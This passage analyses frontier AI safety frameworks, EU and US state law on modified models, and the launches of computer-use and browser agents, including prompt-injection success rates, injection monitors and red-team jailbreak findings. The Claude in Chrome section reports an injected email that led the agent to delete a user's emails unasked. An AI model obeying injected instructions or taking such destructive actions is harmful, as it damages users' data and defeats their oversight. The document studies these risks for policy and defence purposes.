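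The policy also had numerical triggers for testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after improvements made since training had accumulated for a set period. Anthropic extended that period from three months to six in October 2024. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both produces a ninefold increase.

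New tools and better harnesses counted as improvements made after training, so companies had to review them only at scheduled deadlines. A company could add a powerful tool one month after an assessment and not reach the next deadline for another five months. Davidson and colleagues had found that a single technique could help as much on some tests as a fivefold increase in training compute. A fivefold increase in effective compute would have required a new review immediately, but a tool with the same effect could go without one until the next deadline.

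The fixed schedule had other problems. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It lengthened the interval to six months partly because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of improving the tests.

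This experience partly supports OpenAI's looser wording, because a company can meet an exact deadline with a poor test. But exact rules are much easier to enforce. Anyone with the dates can see that a test was three days late, while "no longer reasonably applicable" gives an outsider very little to check.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its safety framework on 24 February, dropping the unilateral commitment to pause and separating what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

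Every company can make this argument, and if each will stop only when the others do, none will stop. Anthropic tries to limit this problem with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protections, delaying if necessary.

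Neither commitment applies when a rival is equally advanced and less careful, which is the situation the rewrite was designed for. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will still hold back a model when no binding rule requires it. However, the company can end this voluntary pause when it likes, and the pause applies to new models, so it remains unclear what happens to features added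 to existing ones.

### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It relies mainly on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

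A new feature on an old model triggers neither analysis. The next Risk Report may cover it, but a report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic launches a feature just after the cutoff and publishes its next report six months after the current one, about seven months could pass before any required report covers the feature.

The policy still places some constraints on features between Risk Reports. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy deviations. For example, if a connector bypassed a filter mentioned in the last report, Anthropic would have to disclose this, generally in the next report. The policy also recommends that developers show that the products through which people use a model ("product surfaces") won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely.

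Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, which adds no requirement for board approval.

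The reports are long and focus on models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends nearly 60 pages on the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings, going through a series of claims one by one. Anthropic shares the full text with at least 200 employees and a redacted version with the public. It must arrange an outside review, public or private, if the trust asks for one. It must also arrange a public review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions hide information important to judging the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company doesn't have to wait for their comments before a launch.

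Like OpenAI, Anthropic handles lesser harms outside its safety framework. It says that its Usage Policy and its research on social effects address concerns below the level of catastrophe.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Five other large developers have frameworks of the same general type. The comparison here uses their 2025 editions, and later revisions may differ.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This could cover some features, though the wording refers to the model and not the product around it. Google also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

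Microsoft comes closest to recognising that an unchanged model can become more capable. Its February 2025 framework calls for a new check at least every six months to detect capability gains from fine-tuning and tool use. Like Anthropic's old schedule, this could leave months between a launch and the next check. Amazon's framework, from the same month, avoids that delay by requiring a new evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully improve a deployed model's capabilities, but Amazon has to decide whether adding a browser counts as such an update.

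Meta's framework, also from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its tests are meant to account for tools an attacker might add, so a thorough first test could cover some later features.

xAI set numerical limits in August 2025. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Outsiders can check such numbers easily. The honesty limit is very lenient, however, and a score from before a feature launch reveals little about the product afterwards unless xAI runs the test again.

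| Company and edition | What triggers a review | Are features named? | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers | Yes, if they make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Test scope, results and reasons for major deployments |
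| Anthropic, July 2026 | A report every three to six months; extra analysis for significantly more capable or risky models | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust approval in some cases | Redacted Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No | An internal governance body | Model cards and safety reports |
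| Meta, February 2025 | Development or release of a frontier model | Not as a trigger; tests allow for added tools | A leadership team | Some evaluation information with releases |
| xAI, August 2025 | Deployment, judged against numerical limits | Only as something xAI may restrict to certain users | xAI, which assigns staff to own particular risks | Selected test results |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Checks during development, before deployment and at least every six months | Tool use and fine-tuning are | Executives responsible for AI governance | Summary information in model documentation |
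| Amazon, February 2025 | A new frontier model, or a major update that could meaningfully improve capabilities | No | Senior leadership | Evaluation information at model launch |

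## What does the law require when a feature changes a released model?

A company that ignores its own safety framework used to risk little more than embarrassment, but the European Union and California can now penalize it, and New York will be able to from 1 January 2027. None of the three requires government approval before a feature launches. The EU's rules come closest to requiring a new review, and they list added tools as a possible reason for one. The two states mainly require companies to publish information, and each company decides when an old model has changed enough to need a new report.

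### The European Union's triggers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

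The Act states these duties in general terms, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't follow it can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

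A company that signs the Code must prepare a Model Report for each model it releases. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that its model can't carry out a long cyberattack because no product lets it work for more than an hour. That argument would fail if the company later released a product that let the model work for a week.

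Under the Code, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. This can be a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do), for example through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computation a model uses while it works). It can also be a material change in how the model is used or in its "integrations into AI systems". Most of the features covered here could qualify. A browser is a tool, an email connector is an integration, and an always-on mode uses more inference compute.

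When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish it before putting the change on the market. The company must also redo the full risk assessment, although it can reuse any parts that still apply. Anthropic's policy is looser, since a feature can launch months before the next required Risk Report.

For a full assessment, the Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations and usually requires independent outside evaluators. A product team that wants to launch next week therefore has a strong incentive to argue that its change isn't "material".

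Companies must also give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed.
- The company will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

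A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release an update, and users may have the new feature before the office has read about it. The company has five business days after its own internal approval to share the updated report, and sometimes up to 15 more if it provides an interim version.

The Code covers more kinds of harm than the company frameworks do. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether other risks are systemic, and the Code's examples include risks to privacy and public mental health. Signatories could therefore have to assess the risks of a memory feature or an AI companion. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could argue that privacy leaks don't qualify because a much weaker model can leak a private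 conversation just as easily.

Much also depends on what companies foresee. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for systems whose capabilities depend on the tools connected to them, so a company acting in good faith may fail to list the condition that later matters most.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models by requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. The Next Web (August 2026) reported that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a global turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

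### "Substantially modified" in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

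These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and the kinds of output the model produces. It also summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

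SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. In effect, each developer writes the test for when it has to report. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) interprets the requirement as a duty for the developer to define the term.

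If a large developer breaks its published framework, including that test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Changing the test is easier. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore relax its test, launch a feature and publish the relaxed version a few weeks later. The law doesn't define "material modification" either, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

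Lawyers appear to have debated little in public so far whether adding a tool or memory to a released model counts as a substantial modification. The law's text can be read two ways.

On the narrow reading, only changes to the trained model count. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, including computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications." Adding a browser or memory store doesn't increase that total. The law also treats "other software" as something a customer combines with a model, which suggests that the harness is separate from the model.

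The broad reading starts from a different definition, in which SB 53 describes an AI model as a "machine-based system" that varies in its autonomy and can influence physical or virtual environments. Tools and an always-on mode change both a model's autonomy and its influence. One of the catastrophic risks in the law is a cyberattack or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model can hardly do either without tools. The legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

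The narrow reading fits the wording better when the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning is more likely to count because it changes the model itself, but the company still has to decide whether the change is "substantial".

### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act isn't in force yet. The New York State Senate's code page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely following California's law, with a few important differences.

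Both laws require a transparency report under the same conditions, including when a company releases a "substantially modified" model, but neither defines that term. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified, while California requires them only to describe their approach. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

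Future rules under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may make the biggest difference for features. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law. Those rules could clarify whether new tools count under the law, and the office can also consider additional reporting requirements.

### How OpenAI applies the rules

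OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its official framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework it follows for the EU's Code. The document is worded more loosely than the Code in several places.

| | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of changes that may require an update | Further training, added tools, more inference compute, or materially changed integrations | Further training that materially changes capabilities, or integrations that materially increase risk |
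| Every six months, for the most capable models | Update the report unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed | Capabilities haven't materially changed |
| Lighter evaluations | Required at appropriate trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

The third row matters most for features. If OpenAI connected an old model to email, the model's capabilities might stay the same while its affordances changed a great deal. In that case, the company could skip the six-monthly update under its own wording, but it couldn't use that exception under the Code. However, OpenAI's examples of triggers aren't a complete list, and the full framework it must give the AI Office may be more precise than the public summary.

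OpenAI limits its rule on updating reports to models covered by the EU's AI Act. This limit may matter little in practice, since OpenAI sells many of the same models in Europe and America. But OpenAI's document contains no explicit test for when a model is "substantially modified" under California's law. The nearest equivalent is its list of possible triggers for lighter evaluations: the release of an updated model, and any reason to think a model's risk profile may have materially changed.

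OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, mentions "significant new features". But California can penalize a company for breaking the framework it adopts under the law, which for OpenAI is the governance document. If OpenAI skipped a feature review that the Preparedness Framework requires, it would break its voluntary rules, but California might have no clear ground for a penalty.

### A year-old model gets access to email

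Suppose a large company released a frontier model in December 2025. A year later, it leaves the weights unchanged but adds an always-on mode that reads the user's email, sends replies and starts tasks overnight. The original Model Report relied on tests lasting up to four hours and assumed that a person would start every task.

Under the EU's Code, the company has to decide whether the new mode materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. For loss of control, it almost certainly does, because the model no longer waits for a person to start each task, so the company should finish a new assessment before launch. For biological weapons, email access may add very little risk, and the company could reuse its earlier assessment.

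The outcome might be different if the original tests had included email and week-long runs. The Code requires companies to test models under the conditions in which they expect them to be used, including in products they are planning or considering. A company whose original tests covered those conditions well could reasonably launch the new mode without another full assessment. The six-monthly update probably wouldn't apply, because a year-old model is unlikely to be among the company's most capable.

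The company might also dispute the deadline. The Code requires an update before launch when the trigger is "a deliberate change to a model", but otherwise allows a reasonable time. The company could argue that it changed the product, not the model, but the Code's glossary weakens this argument by treating versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the full process applies ahead of "a significant update" to a model, but doesn't specify how large a change has to be.

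Under California's SB 53, whether a company must publish a new report depends first on its own published test for which changes count. If the test covers only retraining, the company will say that a feature added without retraining requires no new report. If it covers major changes in autonomy or access, the company must publish a report by the day it launches such a change. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a particular safety test. The report summarises the assessments the company carried out under its own framework, so it may contain little if the framework didn't require a new assessment.

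Most email theft would also fall far below California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property losses. In the earlier example of an email attack that fooled 20,000 people, losses would have to average more than $50,000 per person to exceed it.

New York requires nothing if the company launches the mode in December 2026. If the company launches it in January 2027, it faces the same question as in California, but it must have explained its test in detail.

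Some duties apply after launch even if the company decides the new mode isn't a substantial modification. If the agent carried out a serious cyberattack, a company following the Code would have to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours, but both require reports only for "critical safety incidents", which exclude most ordinary failures of an email assistant.

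### Proposals in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so it would cover a later feature only if adding it counted as a new release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could cover an agent that gained email access long after its release, whether or not anyone called the change a modification. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic has proposed a federal rule that companies update their system cards when they "substantially" modify a model, which would leave Congress to decide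 what counts as substantial, a question California left to the companies.

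## How did companies decide to let models operate computers and browsers?

Between October 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let their models operate computers and web browsers. Most of these launches came before regulators could enforce the new AI laws, so the companies relied on their own rules and tests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was the only one of these products that its developer treated as having reached a dangerous level of capability. Prompt injection was a problem for all three companies, but no company stated in its launch documents how low the attack success rate had to be before release.

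### Anthropic's computer use

Anthropic released computer use to developers as a public beta in October 2024, with an updated version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains how the feature works. The model receives a screenshot, counts how many pixels the cursor must move to reach the right button, and clicks or types. It then gets a new screenshot and chooses the next step. Developers had previously built special tools for each task, but Claude could now try almost any program made for people.

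Anthropic trained Claude to operate computers using a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training. Claude learned to use other software faster than the company expected, but it was still clumsy. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model and 70–75% for people. It couldn't drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that appeared between two screenshots. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost all the footage. In another, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

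Anthropic assessed computer use under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that the model remained at AI Safety Level 2, so it did not need stronger protections. The company reasoned that computer use mainly made it easier for the model to apply skills it already had. It therefore worried more about present-day harms than about catastrophes.

Anthropic also used this finding in its case for releasing the feature early. Later models might need Level 3 or 4 protections, and computer use could increase their risks. Anthropic judged it better to start dealing with the problems "before the stakes are too high" than to first add computer use to a far more dangerous model. This argument assumes that computer use would arrive eventually, and that lessons from a model that fails most tasks would still apply to one that completes them.

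The Level 2 finding also did not cover prompt injection, because a web page can mislead a model at any safety level. Anthropic identified injection as a concern but put most of its own effort into preventing misuse by users. It built classifiers, models that flag particular kinds of content, to detect abuse. With a US election approaching, it monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It advised developers to take precautions against injection and gave them guidance alongside its sample code. The announcement contains no success rate for injection attacks.

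Some people at OpenAI thought Anthropic had been careless. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote on X that Anthropic had "just released a computer-using agent without any safety mitigations" (quoted in Barlow, *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon*). He added that OpenAI would have faced a backlash for a similar release. An update of 7 January 2025 to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024) called the criticism recent. The Information reported that some OpenAI employees found Anthropic's attitude "laissez faire", because it had acknowledged the danger of prompt injection and then told developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data (cited in Landymore, *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*).

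Zaremba's claim was wrong as worded, since Anthropic did have safeguards against misuse. The complaint about prompt injection was fairer, because Anthropic left much of the defence against it to developers. OpenAI was also a competitor and had no agent of its own on the market, reportedly because it was still working on the same problem.

### Operator

OpenAI launched its agent, Operator, as a research preview on 23 January 2025. In *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI offered it first to US subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Operator used a new model built on GPT-4o and worked in its own browser, which kept it away from the files on the user's computer. It could still reach any account the user logged in to.

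OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the company's review of Operator. Under the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI carried over GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion (Medium) and cybersecurity (Low). It ran new tests only on biology and on the ability to acquire resources and run copies of a model, the two areas where it thought using a mouse and keyboard might matter. Operator completed 1% of the biology tasks. In the other tests, it could often rent a powerful cloud computer and sometimes ran a small language model, but it never loaded a larger one or earned money. OpenAI rated both risks Low.

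These Low ratings depended partly on Operator's trouble reading text in screenshots. When asked for the opening letters of a virus's published genetic sequence, it found the right page in all ten attempts but answered incorrectly each time because it misread or miscounted the letters. It had the same trouble with Bitcoin addresses and passwords for software services. A tool that reads text directly could remove much of this weakness. Six months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent such a tool, a terminal where it can type commands.

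OpenAI also tested for ordinary mistakes by running the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

The main remedy was a confirmation policy that required Operator to ask the user before it completed a purchase, sent an email or took another action with outside effects. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That estimate holds only if users notice the error when Operator asks, and people who have approved 50 correct orders may not read the next one closely.

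For more sensitive tasks, Operator handed control to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transactions. On email and some other sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user stopped paying attention. This kind of safeguard makes sense only when a person is at the screen, and always-on agents such as OpenAI's dots run without one there.

OpenAI tested the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had succeeded against earlier versions. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them with no safeguards, 47% when the model's instructions warned about injection, and 23%, or about seven scenarios, after all the work on the model itself. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

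A separate model, the injection monitor, checked the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible attack. It caught the one concerning case and 99% of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, and it wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. After one of those sessions, OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The company could evidently patch the monitor quickly, but the earlier version had missed about a fifth of the attacks red-teamers had just invented, and criminals would invent more after launch.

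Willison predicted many new kinds of successful attack once the public began to explore Operator. He advised users to start a fresh session for each task so that the agent wouldn't still be logged in to earlier sites. OpenAI acknowledged that its red-teamers, from 20 countries, might not have found the worst risks because they had to avoid causing real harm and sometimes built mock websites and emails for their tests.

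In March 2025, OpenAI let selected developers build the same model into their own products. It warned that an attack could do more damage if the model controlled a whole computer rather than just a browser, and that developers could rewrite the instructions that kept the model within its rules. The model scored only 38.1% on OSWorld. OpenAI kept its injection checks and supplied a ready-made isolated environment, but also relied on developers to isolate and supervise the agent. This was closer to Anthropic's approach than one would expect from Zaremba's criticism.

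### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined abilities the company had previously released separately. It had Operator's browser and the research skills of deep research, along with a terminal and connectors to services such as Google Drive. It ran on a newly trained model from the same family as OpenAI's o3. The product had all three elements of the lethal trifecta.

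OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that the company would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry. The threshold for High was a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model could. It explained that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over it, even if no single improvement looked important. This was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*

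The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models, but above the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on fixing faulty laboratory protocols | Best of OpenAI's models, but below the median expert score of 42% |
| Questions on practical know-how | Above 63%, a score that beats four in five PhD experts, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
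| Designing new biological threats | No significant help beyond existing resources |
| Ten questions needing a thorough literature search | Four correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

The last result, from the outside biosecurity organisation SecureBio, best shows what the added tools could do. SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. It considered some of these abilities new and particularly useful to someone planning harm. The comparison favoured the agent because SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. During other tests, the product seemed to change. The agent stopped making long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, which lowered its scores.

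OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that rarely refused. The experts thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. But it still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that releasing the model without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

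The agent's results in hacking and AI research were similar to o3's, and OpenAI kept its rating below High in both. The company ran many of the hacking tests without web browsing so that the agent couldn't look up solutions. This made the comparison with o3 fairer but left out one of the product's main tools.

### The biology safeguards

OpenAI treated the product as High, so its staff had to write a safeguards report before launch. Based on that report, the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the protections were sufficient.

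OpenAI first worked out how someone might use the agent to make a weapon. It concluded that they would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice. It then built several layers of protection:

- **Training.** The model had to refuse any help with weapons and give only general answers on research that could also be used for harm.
- **Monitoring.** A fast classifier checked all traffic for biology. A slower reasoning model then examined anything the classifier flagged and could block dangerous content, including in the agent's use of tools.
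- **Enforcement.** Automated systems and human reviewers looked for offenders, whom OpenAI could ban or, in extreme cases, report to the police.
- **Repair.** OpenAI paid selected researchers to find universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past the safeguards on many different questions, and set up a team to fix them.

No layer was reliable alone. The trained model gave safe answers to 88% of the difficult prompts written by expert red-teamers. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a hard test set. If these failures were independent, about 2.4% of the difficult prompts would get a dangerous answer past all three. The true rate could be much higher, because a prompt that gets past one model may well get past another. The monitoring also hindered legitimate users, since about 35% of what the reasoning monitor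 flagged in the hard test was acceptable.

Outside testers found ways around the safeguards in early versions of OpenAI's agent. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed these 16 cases or decided that the content was allowed. The UK's AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, helped by inside information that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, and OpenAI patched them. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning. But it thought the agent was harder to jailbreak than comparable models it had tested.

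OpenAI then tested whether the protected product helped novices. Contractors with science backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes about abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and the average on anthrax was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. The study was large enough to detect only a large effect and found none, so a moderate effect remains possible, particularly for abrin.

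OpenAI drew a broader conclusion from the quizzes than they could support. It cited them as evidence that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions. But OpenAI itself described the danger as involving weeks or months of effort, and a one-hour quiz can't show what a patient person would learn over that long.

### Two readings of the biology decision

Teran assessed the safeguards favourably in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Teran praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof, publishing so much detail and inviting outside testers. The open questions were practical, such as how quickly OpenAI would catch real offenders and how it would vet the scientists it planned to give a less restricted version.

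OpenAI's own framework sets a harder standard. Earlier launches could be defended on the grounds that the models were too weak to cause severe harm. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on its safeguards, so gaps in their description matter much more. The framework requires strong protection against both misuse and theft of the model's weights. The system card describes its security against theft in one general section and doesn't state whether it met the High standard. It also reports no tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

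The timing of the classification is also hard to explain. ChatGPT agent matched o3 on many of the tests, and OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without treating it as High. If small improvements justified caution in July, it is unclear why o3, which was so close to the threshold, didn't justify it in April. OpenAI hadn't specified which scores would make a model High, so outsiders can't tell whether the July decision was early or late.

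Teran's praise and these objections can both be right, because OpenAI did more than most of the industry but left parts of its own standard difficult to check. On the public evidence, the launch didn't cross the biology threshold without safeguards, but there is too little evidence on security to confirm that OpenAI met every requirement.

### Injection in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's framework covered the biology risk, while the danger of a hijacked agent fell mostly outside it. OpenAI acknowledged that injection could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent had so many tools at once. The company published the share of attacks that the model resisted, without counting the help it would get from monitors and confirmations. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives these failure rates:

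| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft in the text browser | 0.5% | No figure |
| Irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 5% | 11% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 22% | 20% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 33% | 25% |

The new agent was therefore better at ignoring stray instructions but somewhat worse at protecting data than the version of Operator it replaced. It refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for Operator with o3, but it asked for confirmation before every purchase or payment in its tests.

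OpenAI responded by limiting what a hijacked agent could do. It turned off ChatGPT's memory, kept watch mode for sensitive sites, and let the terminal download only images and certain datasets. But it wrote that it might revisit all three restrictions, and it didn't name any test result it would require before doing so.

### Claude in the browser

Anthropic moved more slowly with its browser extension, first called Claude for Chrome and later Claude in Chrome. On 26 August 2025, it started a pilot with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) described browser agents as inevitable and argued that internal testing couldn't reproduce how people browse. The company wanted to learn more about attacks before a wider release.

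Anthropic had already tested Claude on 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios, using an experimental autonomous mode that removed most requests for the user's approval. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, the attacker sent an email that posed as a message from the user's employer and asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted the user's emails without asking the user to confirm.

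Anthropic then gave Claude better instructions, added classifiers and blocked financial, adult and piracy sites. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%, lower than the rate for its older computer use feature. In a smaller test of four attacks specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see but an agent can read, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be wise without completely reliable protection. The pilot's design partly addresses this criticism. Users approved risky actions by default, and Anthropic measured the rate in a more dangerous mode without those approvals. Anthropic also told participants to avoid financial, medical and other sensitive sites. Still, one in nine is a poor result for a tool that can read email, and users who got tired of approving actions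 could switch to the mode Anthropic had tested.

Anthropic opened its browser extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to all paid plans on 18 December. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* explains that better defences contributed to the decision to expand access in November. When an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment, about 1% of its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk and that it hadn't solved prompt injection.

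In August, Anthropic had said that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. A fall to 1% fits that description, but a fall to 3% might too. Anthropic kept the product at 1,000 users for months because of this standard, but the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to check whether the product had met it.

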